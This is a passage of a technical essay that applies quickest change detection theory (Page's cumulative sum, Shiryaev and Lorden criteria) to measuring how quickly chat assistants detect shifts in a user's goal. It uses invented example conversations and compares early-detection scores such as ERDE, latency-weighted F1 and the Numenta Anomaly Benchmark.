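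Statisticians study this trade-off under the name *quickest change detection*. An observer receives measurements one at a time, and the process that produces them changes at an unknown moment. The observer has to raise an alarm soon after the change while keeping false alarms before it rare. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) surveys the theory and lists uses including quality control in factories, computer security and epidemic detection.

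The theory describes a detector by two averages. The *mean time between false alarms*, $\gamma$, is the average number of turns before the detector reports a shift when the goal never changes. The *expected detection delay* is the average latency $\mathbb{E}[r-\tau \mid r \ge \tau]$, where the goal shifts at turn $\tau$ and the detector registers a shift at turn $r$.

A tester can estimate $\gamma$ by dividing the number of turns without a shift by the number of false alarms. Assistant A raised one false alarm in 18 such turns. Assistant B raised none, which is weak evidence about its true average. An assistant that raised a false alarm every seven turns on average would still raise none in 18 turns about 6% of the time.

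### Page's cumulative sum

Shewhart's control charts, the earliest used in factories, compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored the earlier ones. That works for large changes but is slow to catch small ones. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called the cumulative sum, or CuSum.

In a conversation, each user message first gets a score,

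$$s_t = \log\frac{P(\text{message } t \mid \text{the goal has changed})}{P(\text{message } t \mid \text{the goal has not changed})}.$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. A message with a score of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely if the goal has changed as if it hasn't, and a negative score favours the old goal. The running total starts at $W_0 = 0$, and each message updates it by

$$W_t = \max(0,\ W_{t-1} + s_t).$$

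The detector reports a shift when $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$.

In the following invented conversation, the user asks at turn 1 for a weekend for two in Porto. The companion drops out just before turn 7, but the user never mentions it. The last column is for a method described below.

| Turn | What the user asks about | Score | Cumulative sum | Probability of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A double room near the river | −1.0 | 0 | 4% |
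| 3 | A quiet bar with a view | −0.5 | 0 | 9% |
| 4 | The price of a single room | +1.5 | 1.5 | 49% |
| 5 | A hotel with a king-size bed | −1.0 | 0.5 | 30% |
| 6 | A tasting menu to share | −1.0 | 0 | 18% |
| 7 | Guided walks in a group | +0.8 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 8 | Whether it is safe to walk back alone at night | +1.2 | 2.0 | 77% |
| 9 | A river cruise | −0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 10 | The price of one train ticket | +1.5 | 3.2 | 93% |

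With a threshold of 3, the detector reports the shift at turn 10, a latency of 3. With a threshold of 1.5, it would raise a false alarm at turn 4. A detector that scored each message on its own could not avoid that false alarm and still react to the train ticket, because the two messages have the same score and only the messages before them differ.

Never letting the sum fall below zero also speeds up detection. Without this rule, the sum would be −2.0 after turn 6 and only 1.2 by turn 10. The longer the user had talked about a weekend for two before the companion dropped out, the further below zero the sum would have fallen, and the longer it would take to recover.

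### Shiryaev's cost and Lorden's worst case

Page designed a practical method and did not prove it the best. Shiryaev (1963), in *On Optimum Methods in Quickest Detection Problems*, derived the best rule when the observer knows how likely a change is beforehand. In the simplest version, the goal has a fixed probability $\rho$ of changing at each turn. If $p_t$ is the probability that it has changed by turn $t$, each message updates the odds by

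$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_{t-1} + (1-p_{t-1})\rho}{(1-p_{t-1})(1-\rho)}\; e^{s_t}.$$

The last column of the table uses $\rho = 0.1$. The assistant switches as soon as $p_t$ reaches a fixed level, and with a level of 0.8 it again switches at turn 10.

With the right level, this rule minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(r-\tau,\,0)] + \lambda\,P(r < \tau),$$

the average delay plus a penalty $\lambda$ for switching too early. If every stale reply costs 1, then $\lambda$ is the cost ratio. The best level is never higher than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the threshold for a single decision, and can be lower, because an assistant that waits may give several stale replies or still switch too early. Shiryaev also treated the case in which the observer fixes the average time between two false alarms, which suits an assistant that carries on after a mistake.

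Nobody has a reliable value of $\rho$ for intent shifts. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed rules that don't need one. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, trace much of Lorden's early work on the subject to collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The criterion judges a detector by its average delay in the worst case,

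$$\max_{\tau}\ \max_{\text{history before }\tau}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(r-\tau,\,0) \mid \text{history before }\tau\bigr],$$

and looks for the detector that makes this smallest while keeping the mean time between false alarms above a chosen value. (Lorden actually added 1 to every delay, so statisticians, too, disagree about whether an immediate detection scores 0 or 1.)

The cumulative sum is slowest to detect a shift that happens when the sum is at zero, as it was after turn 6. If the companion had dropped out right after the question about a single room, the sum would have started from 1.5, and the messages about group walks and walking alone would have raised it to 3.5, giving a latency of 1.

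Lorden showed that the cumulative sum comes close to the shortest possible worst-case delay when false alarms are very rare. Moustakides later proved that it achieves the shortest possible delay exactly, and *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes that this holds for any allowed rate of false alarms. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a less pessimistic criterion. It still uses the worst turn for the shift, but averages the delay over what came before that turn, given that the detector has not yet raised an alarm.

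Veeravalli and Banerjee suggest using Lorden's criterion when an opponent watches the measurements and picks the worst moment for the change, and Pollak's when the opponent can't see them. What users read affects when they change their minds, even though they aren't opponents. For example, a user may give up on Lisbon because of a hotel price in the assistant's last reply. Lorden's criterion covers such cases, but Pollak's criterion and a fixed $\rho$ don't.

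### Delay grows with the logarithm

Setting the threshold at $b = \log\gamma$ keeps the mean time between false alarms at $\gamma$ turns or more. After a shift, the sum rises on average by

$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{message}\mid\text{changed})}{P(\text{message}\mid\text{not changed})}\right]$$

per turn, where the average is over messages written after the shift. This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It measures how much evidence a typical message gives that the goal has changed, so it is small if users write much as they did before. Dividing the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb gives

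$$\text{expected delay} \approx \frac{\log \gamma}{D}.$$

Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that no detector can beat this bound in the limit of very rare false alarms, and that the cumulative sum reaches it.

Suppose each message after a shift gives one nat of evidence. With one false alarm in 20 turns, the delay is about $\log 20 = 3.0$ turns. With one in 400 turns, it is about $\log 400 = 6.0$. Making false alarms 20 times as rare therefore adds about three turns to the delay. At three nats per message it would add one turn, and at half a nat it would add six.

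Faint changes take far longer to detect. In one example from Veeravalli and Banerjee, the average of a noisy signal shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation, which gives 0.005 nats of information per measurement. Their detector needed about 500 measurements to register the shift.

### Where conversations depart from the theory

An explicit announcement supplies nearly all the evidence at once. If a message such as "Let's do Porto instead of Lisbon" is 10,000 times as likely after a change of mind as without one, its score is 9.2 nats. That immediately crosses the threshold for one false alarm in 400 turns, and even the threshold for one in 9,000, so the stricter threshold doesn't delay detection. Assistant B offered a hotel in Lisbon after that message, so it must have misread or ignored the message rather than waited for stronger evidence. The trade-off matters mainly for silent and gradual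 shifts, and for proposals the user has yet to decide on.

The simplest version of the theory also assumes that, apart from the change itself, each measurement is independent of the ones before, but a user's messages depend on each other. After asking about a single room, the user might ask whether it has a window. The second question follows from the first and adds little evidence about the number of travellers. A detector that gave it another 1.5 would reach a sum of 3 and raise a false alarm. The remedy is to score each message given everything before it. Veeravalli and Banerjee report Lai's result that the same limit on delay then holds, with $D$ replaced by the long-run average of these scores. But this requires the average to settle, which it is unlikely to do in a chat of 20 messages, one of which may hold most of the evidence.

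The detector also needs a description of the new goal in advance, but a traveller might change the city, the month, the number of people or the whole task. One solution, which goes back to Lorden, is to try every combination of new goal and turn at which the shift could have happened, and use the one that best fits the messages. For a change in a single number, this method does as well in the limit as one that is given the new value. A user's possible goals are much harder to list, and a longer list makes it more likely that one of them fits by chance.

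The basic theory assumes an observer who only watches, but an assistant can also ask questions. The reply to "Are you travelling alone now?" may bring more evidence than five ordinary messages. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) deals with a decision maker whose policy affects how much evidence arrives at each step. The more evidence a policy produces, the shorter the delay. An assistant that asks many questions may therefore have lower latency and fewer false alarms than one that asks none, without being any better at reading messages, which is another reason to count an assistant's questions.

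Another method from the survey by Veeravalli and Banerjee, designed for measurements that cost money, could help an assistant decide when to ask the user about their goal. It takes no measurements while the probability of a change is below a lower threshold. Above that, it measures at every step until the probability reaches an upper threshold, where it raises the alarm. In tests on normally distributed data, it used less than half as many measurements before the change as the standard method, and its delay was at most 10% longer. Unlike this method, an assistant would still get evidence from the user's ordinary messages when it wasn't asking questions.

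Finally, conversations are short, and the formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee compared a refined version of it with simulations. When the chance of a false alarm was 12%, the formula gave an average delay of 10.3 steps, but the simulated delay was 6.9. When the chance was about 1 in 180,000, the two values were 30.2 and 27.6. The gap shrank by less than one step, so the formula predicts the extra delay from a stricter setting better than it predicts the delay itself.

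A mean of 400 turns between false alarms is hard to interpret when a chat ends after 20. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that when false alarms are rare, the waiting time for one is close to exponential. The chance of at least one in $n$ turns without a shift is therefore about $1 - e^{-n/\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the mean number of turns between false alarms. For 20 turns, this is 5% if $\gamma$ is 400 and 63% if $\gamma$ is 20, though the approximation is rougher in the second case. In a short chat, a strict threshold can also delay detection until it is too late. If the delay is six turns, the chat ends before the assistant can react to a shift at turn 16 of 20.

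### Comparing assistants at the same false-alarm rate

The exact formula may not carry over to conversations, but the need to measure both quantities together does. Two more invented assistants, H and J, illustrate this. Each flags user messages that look like a change of goal. H flags 20% of messages before a shift and 80% after it, while J, which is less accurate, flags 30% and 70%. Both keep a cumulative sum that goes up by one for each flagged message and down by one for each unflagged message, but never below zero. They switch when the sum reaches a set threshold.

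The averages below are exact for independent messages. The delays assume the worst case, where the sum is zero when the shift happens.

| Points needed to switch | H: turns between false alarms | H: delay | J: turns between false alarms | J: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 30 | 1.8 | 14 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 135 | 3.5 | 44 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 560 | 5.1 | 115 | 7.2 |

If H's developer requires three points and J's requires two, J detects shifts a turn sooner and would rank first in a table of latencies. But J then raises a false alarm every 14 turns, compared with every 135 for H. J would have to wait for four points to make its false alarms almost as rare as H's, and its delay would then rise to 7.2 turns, twice H's.

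The table also shows that delay grows roughly with the logarithm of how rare false alarms are. Going from two points to four makes H's false alarms almost 19 times as rare and adds 3.3 turns of delay, close to the 3.5 that the formula predicts. The formula is much less accurate for the delay at two points, where it gives 4.1 turns instead of 1.8.

Plotting delay against the time between false alarms for every threshold gives a curve for each assistant. H's curve lies below J's throughout, so H is the better detector however a user weighs the two errors. If two curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the user will accept. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, notes that most research fixes the frequency of false alarms and minimises the delay. Mei also studies the reverse, fixing the delay and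 minimising the frequency of false alarms, which makes sense for a service whose users leave after, say, two replies that address their old goal.

A chat assistant has no threshold to adjust, so a tester has to draw the curve another way. After each user message, the tester can question the assistant in a copy of the conversation, as in the remedy suggested for Intent-Eval, but ask how likely it is that the goal has changed and apply different thresholds to the answers. The tester can also run the assistant under several instructions, from "follow any hint" to "switch only when the user confirms". If neither is possible, the tester can measure only one point on the curve, for the assistant as sold. A second assistant is clearly better only if it improves on delay or false alarms without doing worse on the other.

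The ranking of detection methods can still depend on when the goal shifts occur in the test conversations. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) compares Page's cumulative sum method with a method that adds up the evidence for every possible shift turn. It cites earlier work by Pollak and Siegmund, in which the cumulative sum was faster for changes at the very start and the other method was faster for changes long afterwards. A test should therefore include both early and late shifts.

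The test also needs enough turns without a shift. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant averages fewer than one false alarm in 400 turns, a tester needs about 1,200 shift-free turns with no false alarms. That would take more than 60 conversations like the one about the trip.

### Robots that prepare a reply before the speaker finishes

Researchers have measured a similar trade-off within a single turn of spoken dialogue. A robot can answer faster if it starts before the user finishes a sentence, but the rest of the sentence may change the meaning. For example, a user who says "McDonald's would be nice" could continue "but we ate there yesterday".

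In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot*, Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira (2026) tested a robot that gave directions in a Japanese shopping mall. A detector judged from the user's first words whether their intent had become predictable. If so, the robot prepared a short opening phrase. It spoke this phrase when the user seemed about to finish, while it worked on the full answer. In 58.2% of 251 utterances, the detector fired before the user had finished. The researchers compared this version with one that stayed silent until the full answer was ready and one that always began with a fixed filler such as "I see".

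| Version | Average time to first response | Average pause before the full answer |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 2.45 s | none |
| Fixed filler | 0.94 s | 0.74 s |
| Prepared phrase | 1.15 s | 0.43 s |

The fixed filler came first because it requires no evidence about what the user wants, like a bare acknowledgement. The prepared phrase came slightly later but left a shorter pause before the real answer.

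Twenty of the 251 prepared phrases (8%) disrupted the dialogue, but only one of them named the wrong kind of destination, so 8% isn't a false-alarm rate. Ten were cut off and eight were vague questions, such as asking a user who wanted to find a particular shop whether they were looking for something. Okafuji and colleagues had also made early mistakes less disruptive by limiting the phrases to ten Japanese characters and forbidding definite statements. They ran the detector in the mall at a single threshold, 0.35, so the experiment doesn't show how many more disruptions an earlier start would have caused.

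## Single scores that combine delay and error

A curve of delay against false alarms shows how an assistant behaves at every level of caution, but ranking assistants requires a single number, and training them usually does too. Researchers in other fields have built scores that combine delay and error. The early risk detection error and latency-weighted F1 come from work on detecting signs of depression in social media posts, and the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark score comes from monitoring servers and machines. All three need changes before they suit conversations, and all three penalize false alarms, though the penalty is not always obvious.

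To test the scores, we can compare assistants A and B on three cases from the trip conversation: the shift to Porto, the shift to the insurance comparison and the rejected trip in June. The scores from depression research measure delay as the number of items a program has read when it decides, so an immediate reply has a delay of $k = 1$. A's delay is 1 on both shifts and B's is 3, and only A has a false alarm.

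### The early risk detection error

Losada and Crestani, in *A Test Collection for Research on Depression and Language Use*, introduced the early risk detection error, or ERDE, in 2016. They collected Reddit posts from 137 people who reported a diagnosis of depression and 755 people who did not. A program reads one person's posts in order and at some point decides whether that person may be depressed. Its cost for that person is

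$$\text{ERDE}_o = \begin{cases} c_{fp} & \text{for a false alarm},\\ c_{fn} & \text{for a miss},\\ lc_o(k)\, c_{tp} & \text{for a correct alert after } k \text{ posts},\\ 0 & \text{for a correct "no"}, \end{cases} \qquad lc_o(k) = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{k-o}}.$$

The final score is the average over all people, and lower is better. The factor $lc_o(k)$ rises from near 0 to near 1 around $k = o$, so *A Text Classification Framework for Simple and Effective Early Depression Detection* (2019) calls $o$ a deadline.

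Losada and Crestani say the costs should depend on the application. For example, they suggest a cost of 1 for a miss and a false-alarm cost equal to the share of positive cases in the data, which stops a program from scoring well by labeling every case negative. Where lateness has severe consequences, they advise setting $c_{tp}$ equal to $c_{fn}$, so that a very late alert is penalized as much as a miss.

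With $o = 2$ and both of those costs at 1, A pays 0.27 for each shift and B pays 0.73:

$$\text{ERDE}(A) = \frac{2(0.269) + c_{fp}}{3}, \qquad \text{ERDE}(B) = \frac{2(0.731)}{3}.$$

A therefore has the lower error if a false alarm has a weight below about 0.92, which is nearly the weight of a missed shift. But a deadline of 2 lies exactly between the two delays and is the most favourable deadline for A.

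| Deadline $o$ | A's cost per shift | B's cost per shift | A is better if a false alarm costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

Two of the three cases are shifts, so the suggested false-alarm cost is 0.67. At that cost, A wins with a deadline of 3 and B wins with a deadline of 4. Counting an immediate reply as a delay of 0 instead of 1 has the same effect as moving the deadline one turn later.

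The choice of cases matters as much. If the tester counts all 20 turns instead of three cases, only a tenth of them contain a shift, so the suggested false-alarm penalty drops to 0.10. With a deadline of 4, A again has the better score, although neither assistant's behavior has changed.

Conversations also differ from the original task because the count has to start at the shift turn. In the depression data, $k$ counts from the oldest available post, which some people wrote years after their diagnosis. The program in that task also makes one final decision per person, while an assistant can switch several times and change back. ERDE would penalize A equally whether it planned for June for two replies or for ten. With a deadline of 2, a delay of 7 turns already gets a penalty of 0.99, so another dozen stale replies would add almost nothing to B's penalty.

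### Criticisms and variants of ERDE

eRisk, a yearly competition on spotting depression and other risks in online posts, adopted ERDE for its first edition in 2017, with deadlines of 5 and 50 posts. The organisers released each person's posts in ten weekly portions, which caused a problem that Trotzek, Koitka and Friedrich (2018), in *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications*, worked out in detail. A program that found all 52 depressed people after the first portion, with no false alarms, would have an ERDE of 10.60% at the deadline of 5. A program that found only 18 of them would have 10.61%. The other 34 had written so many posts per portion that no program could have met the deadline for them.

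Trotzek and colleagues proposed replacing the number of posts in the formula with the percentage of the person's posts read so far. Parapar, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025*, object that nobody knows in advance how much a person will write. The same objection applies to a live chat, where a delay of two replies could be 10% of the conversation or half of it. eRisk stopped releasing the material in portions in 2019 and now releases it one item at a time.

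Parapar and colleagues also complain that ERDE's penalty jumps to 1 too quickly, that a perfect program doesn't get an error of zero, and that the result is hard to interpret. The trip conversation shows the second problem, since A acted on the shifts as early as possible and is still penalized 0.27 for each.

*Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) describes a competition in which even the negative cases were already at some risk, so a program had to recognise when someone crossed a critical threshold. This is closer to detecting an intent shift than the original task was. The paper also suggests giving each person their own deadline. In a conversation, the natural deadline would often be the last reply before an action that can't be undone, such as buying the ticket.

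### Latency-weighted F1

Sadeque and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the latency of depression detection in social media*, proposed latency-weighted F1 as an alternative to ERDE. It multiplies ordinary F1 by a speed factor. In the version that eRisk uses, which Parapar and colleagues set out in full, a correct alert after $k$ items has the penalty

$$\text{penalty}(k) = -1 + \frac{2}{1+e^{-p(k-1)}},$$

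and the score is

$$F_{\text{latency}} = F_1 \times \bigl(1 - \text{median penalty over the correct alerts}\bigr).$$

Higher scores are better. An immediate alert has no penalty, so a perfect program scores 1. The rate $p$ controls how fast the penalty grows.

A has an F1 of 0.80 and no delay penalty, so its score is 0.80 whatever the rate. B has an F1 of 1, and its score is 1 minus the penalty for $k = 3$. B therefore wins if that penalty is below 0.20, which happens when $p$ is below about 0.20. (The two numbers are close only because B is two replies late.)

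Few people could say what rate $p$ they want, but it is easier to choose the number of stale replies, $d$, that should halve the score. The rate is then $p = \ln 3 / d$. The ranking reverses at $d \approx 5.4$, so A ranks higher if a tester chooses five replies and B ranks higher if the tester chooses six.

Sadeque and colleagues chose $p$ so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median number of posts per user. eRisk's value, 0.0078, comes from its 2017 data and halves the score after about 141 further posts. At that rate B scores 0.99, and it would still beat A if it gave 50 stale replies after every shift. Applying the formula to conversations therefore requires a new rate. Trotzek and colleagues also object that the penalty, like ERDE's, depends on the absolute number of posts.

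The original version took the median latency over all positive cases, but eRisk includes only those that the program detects, so an assistant can score higher by missing a shift than by detecting it late. Suppose an assistant faces two shifts, acts on one at once and acts on the other after ten stale replies, with no false alarms. With $p = 0.2$, it scores 0.62. If it had missed the second shift, it would have scored 0.67, because the lost recall lowers the score less than the late detection does. Giving every missed shift a penalty of 1 and including it in the median fixes this by lowering the 0.67 to 0.33. The median would still not reflect how late the slowest detections are.

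### How the two scores ranked the same systems

The 2025 eRisk results show how much the choice of score matters. Programs read discussion threads involving 909 people, of whom 102 were in the depression group. These are five of the 50 runs that teams submitted.

| Run | Precision | Recall | Median delay | ERDE, deadline 5 | ERDE, deadline 50 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR, run 4 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 8 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.82 |
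| Lotu-Ixa, run 3 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| SINAI-UJA, run 1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Capy-team, run 1 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| COTECMAR-UTB, run 1 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

With the deadline of 5, the HIT-SCIR run ties with a SINAI-UJA run in which five out of six alerts were false. HIT-SCIR usually waited for about eight threads, so many of its correct alerts were penalized almost as heavily as misses. With the deadline of 50, its error is less than half of SINAI-UJA's.

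Of the last two runs, Capy-team's raised an alert for practically everyone and COTECMAR-UTB's for almost no one, yet their errors are the same at the deadline of 5. The suggested false-alarm cost produces this result. If a share $\pi$ of the people are positive and a false alarm costs $\pi$, then never raising an alert costs $\pi$ per person, while immediately raising one for everybody costs about $\pi(1-\pi)$. Here those values are 0.11 and 0.10, and they get closer as positive cases become rarer. In a service where 2% of turns contain a shift, an assistant that switched at every message would have almost the same ERDE as one that never switched.

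Latency-weighted F1 separates these runs well, but mainly because it nearly equals F1. The speed factor was at least 0.91 for all but one run, so even a program that waited for 24 threads lost less than a tenth of its score.

### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

Lavin and Ahmad (2015), in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, presented a benchmark for programs that watch a stream of measurements, such as the temperature of a machine, and flag anything unusual. It has 58 files with more than 365,000 measurements. Lavin and Ahmad place a window around each labelled anomaly. The earliest detection in a window counts as a hit, later ones in the same window don't count, and detections outside the windows are false alarms. The value of a detection depends on its position $y$, which is $-1$ at the start of the window and 0 at the end:

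$$s(y) = \frac{2}{1+e^{5y}} - 1.$$

A hit is worth almost 1 at the start of the window and nothing at the end. Beyond the window the value turns negative and approaches $-1$. With positive weights for hits, false alarms and misses, the raw score is

$$S = w_{\text{hit}} \sum_{\text{hits}} s(y) + w_{\text{false}} \sum_{\text{false alarms}} s(y) - w_{\text{miss}} \times \text{missed windows}.$$

Lavin and Ahmad then rescale it so that a program that detects nothing gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100. (The formulas here follow their worked example. Their general formula puts the weights inside the curve, where a detection at the end of the window is worth zero only if the weights for hits and false alarms add up to 2.)

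The weights come in three sets, called application profiles. In the standard profile, a program that makes random detections 10% of the time should average a score of zero. The worked example implies that a false alarm has a weight of 0.11, compared with 1 for a hit. The other two profiles penalise false alarms or misses more heavily. Lavin and Ahmad call these two "somewhat arbitrary", but anyone can change the weights and rescore all the programs.

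In their results, a detector from Numenta, where they both worked, came first under every profile, followed by programs from Twitter and Etsy. A program that gave random scores got 16.8 points under the standard profile rather than 0, because the benchmark sets each program's detection threshold to maximise its score on the same data. An assistant's developer could gain points in the same way by using the test conversations to tune how readily the assistant switches, so the tester should keep a separate set of conversations for the final score.

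The windows need the biggest change. They are centred on the label because Lavin and Ahmad want programs to spot trouble before a person could see it, and a machine may behave oddly for days before it fails. In a conversation, centred windows would favour assistant G, which switched two turns before the user asked for anything. With windows reaching three turns either side of each shift, G would get 0.97 per shift, A 0.85 and B 0.39. The window should start at the shift turn, and its length needs a new rule because the benchmark divides a tenth of each file among its anomalies, which would leave one turn per shift in the trip conversation.

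If each window runs from the shift turn to three turns later, A gets 0.99 per shift and B gets 0.68. A's false alarm comes at turn 10, just after the Porto window closes, so the formula applies only 68% of the full penalty, as if it were a slightly late detection of Porto. With that reduced penalty, A wins if the weight of a false alarm is below 0.89. But the move to June has nothing to do with Porto, so the false alarm should get the full penalty, which lowers the limit to 0.61.

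### The Intent Drift Score and recovery

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment*, a 2025 workshop paper, proposes the Intent Drift Score, which is designed for conversations. The paper defines intent drift as gradual movement away from what the user wants, even though each step may look correct. The score combines semantic, structural and temporal signals and is quick enough to calculate during a conversation. The paper reports that the score has a correlation above 0.82 with human ratings and detects drift earlier than BLEU or ROUGE. Those two measures compare the wording of texts and were not designed to detect drift, so beating them is weak evidence for the score.

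The score is "prefix-monotone", which means it can move in only one direction as the conversation gets longer. If a higher score means more drift, A's score can't go down when A returns to May at turn 12.

Whether A gets credit for the return depends on how such a score combines the evidence. A's running total of wrong replies would reach 2 at turn 11 and stay there because A recovered, while an assistant that kept planning for June until turn 14 would reach 4. A running maximum would give both assistants the same score, because neither does anything worse than plan for the wrong month. A one-way score can therefore show recovery, but only if you compare two assistants or two points in time, because the value at a single turn doesn't show whether the assistant is currently right.

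This may be acceptable for an alarm that tells a person to look at the conversation, but it is a disadvantage for an assistant that should carry on after correcting itself. Page's cumulative sum suits such an assistant better because it falls when the evidence points back to the old goal. *Drift No More?* (2025) also gives a reason to allow movement in both directions, since it models drift as a bounded random process that settles around an equilibrium rather than as a steady decline.

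When the user's intent shifts, for example from Lisbon to Porto, a good assistant moves away from the opening request. A score that compares every reply with that request would penalize the assistant for following the user. The score has to compare each reply with the intent that is active at that turn.

### One number or several

The best argument for a single score is that people have to choose anyway. A company that chooses between a faster assistant and a more careful one has decided how much delay it will accept to avoid one false alarm, and a formula at least puts that decision in writing. Training requires the same kind of decision, because someone has to judge whether an adjustment that makes an assistant faster but less careful is an improvement.

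ERDE can't be used directly as a training target because it isn't differentiable, and the usual training methods depend on calculating how a small change in the model affects the result. *Temporal fine-tuning for early risk detection* (2025) instead uses ERDE to design the quantity that training reduces.

*Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes a program that learns when to raise an alert, with ERDE at a deadline of 50 as the target. In practice, the program learned from examples marked at the first moment the estimated probability of depression passed 0.5, and Chiu used ERDE only to decide when to stop training. Chiu also submitted an otherwise identical version with a fixed threshold. The official results on 523 people were as follows.

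| Version | ERDE, deadline 50 | Precision | Recall | F1 | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Learned timing | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The target improved slightly and everything else got worse. The median alert came after 8 threads instead of 9, but that can't explain the gain, since ERDE with a deadline of 50 scores an alert after 8 threads almost the same as one after 40. The gain more likely came from the learned version raising fewer alerts after the deadline. ERDE penalizes such an alert as much as a miss, so a program can skip late alerts without hurting its ERDE, while its recall falls. The differences are small and come from one test. Still, training an assistant on a score like this would not reward it for switching to the right goal after the deadline, when a user most needs it to switch.

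The main argument against single scores is that they obscure the weights. ERDE's suggested weight for a false alarm is the share of depressed people in a dataset, and the penalty rate in latency-weighted F1 comes from how much those people wrote, so neither is based on harm. Losada and Crestani's first results show the effect. Reading 100 posts per person before deciding gave an F1 of 0.62, with an ERDE of 7.0% at a deadline of 5 posts and 6.7% at 50. Raising an alert as soon as the estimated probability passed 0.5 gave a lower F1 of 0.53 but better ERDEs of 6.0% and 5.3%, although 60% of its alerts were false.

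Choosing better weights and publishing them, as Lavin and Ahmad did, answers the objection only for one user or one task. Readers who weigh late and premature switches differently need separate counts, because they can calculate any weighted score from the counts but can't recover the counts from a weighted score. The break-even ratio of the weights is also more useful to them than a score that uses someone else's ratio.

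Developers can also optimize for the formula instead of what it is meant to measure. *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* (2026) describes a system that questions simulated patients, in a task where some scores fall as the conversation gets longer. It suggests stopping earlier in future to recover the system's place in the rankings that take length into account. This is legitimate and may even suit patients, but it makes the number of questions depend on the formula. Developers can do the same with separate measures, since an assistant that switches at every message can get a latency of 0, but its false alarms would then be reported alongside that latency.

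Some recent evaluations report several measures together. *Cogniscope* (2026), a benchmark that simulates people whose cognitive health may be declining, reports ERDE and the number of days to detection, along with results at false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Results for conversations should likewise include the detection curve, the share of missed shifts and the number of premature and stale replies.

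If training or a ranking needs one number, the total cost of the wrong replies is a better choice than any of the scores above:

$$\text{cost} = C_P \times \text{premature replies} + C_S \times \text{stale replies} + C_Q \times \text{questions}.$$

This score has no deadline after which further delay goes unpenalised, it penalises every reply that A gives about June, and its weights represent harms that a user could recognise. The tester still has to decide how many replies to count after each shift, and should check the count of each error separately after training, in case one fell because the other rose.

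Two benchmarks from 2026 contain parts of a score that combines delay and error. Drift-Bench++ assigns explicit, unequal penalties to rejected proposals and to questions, but it penalizes a proposal that serves the old goal the same as one that serves a goal the user never had. Intent-Eval reports accepted and rejected changes separately, so readers can apply their own weights.
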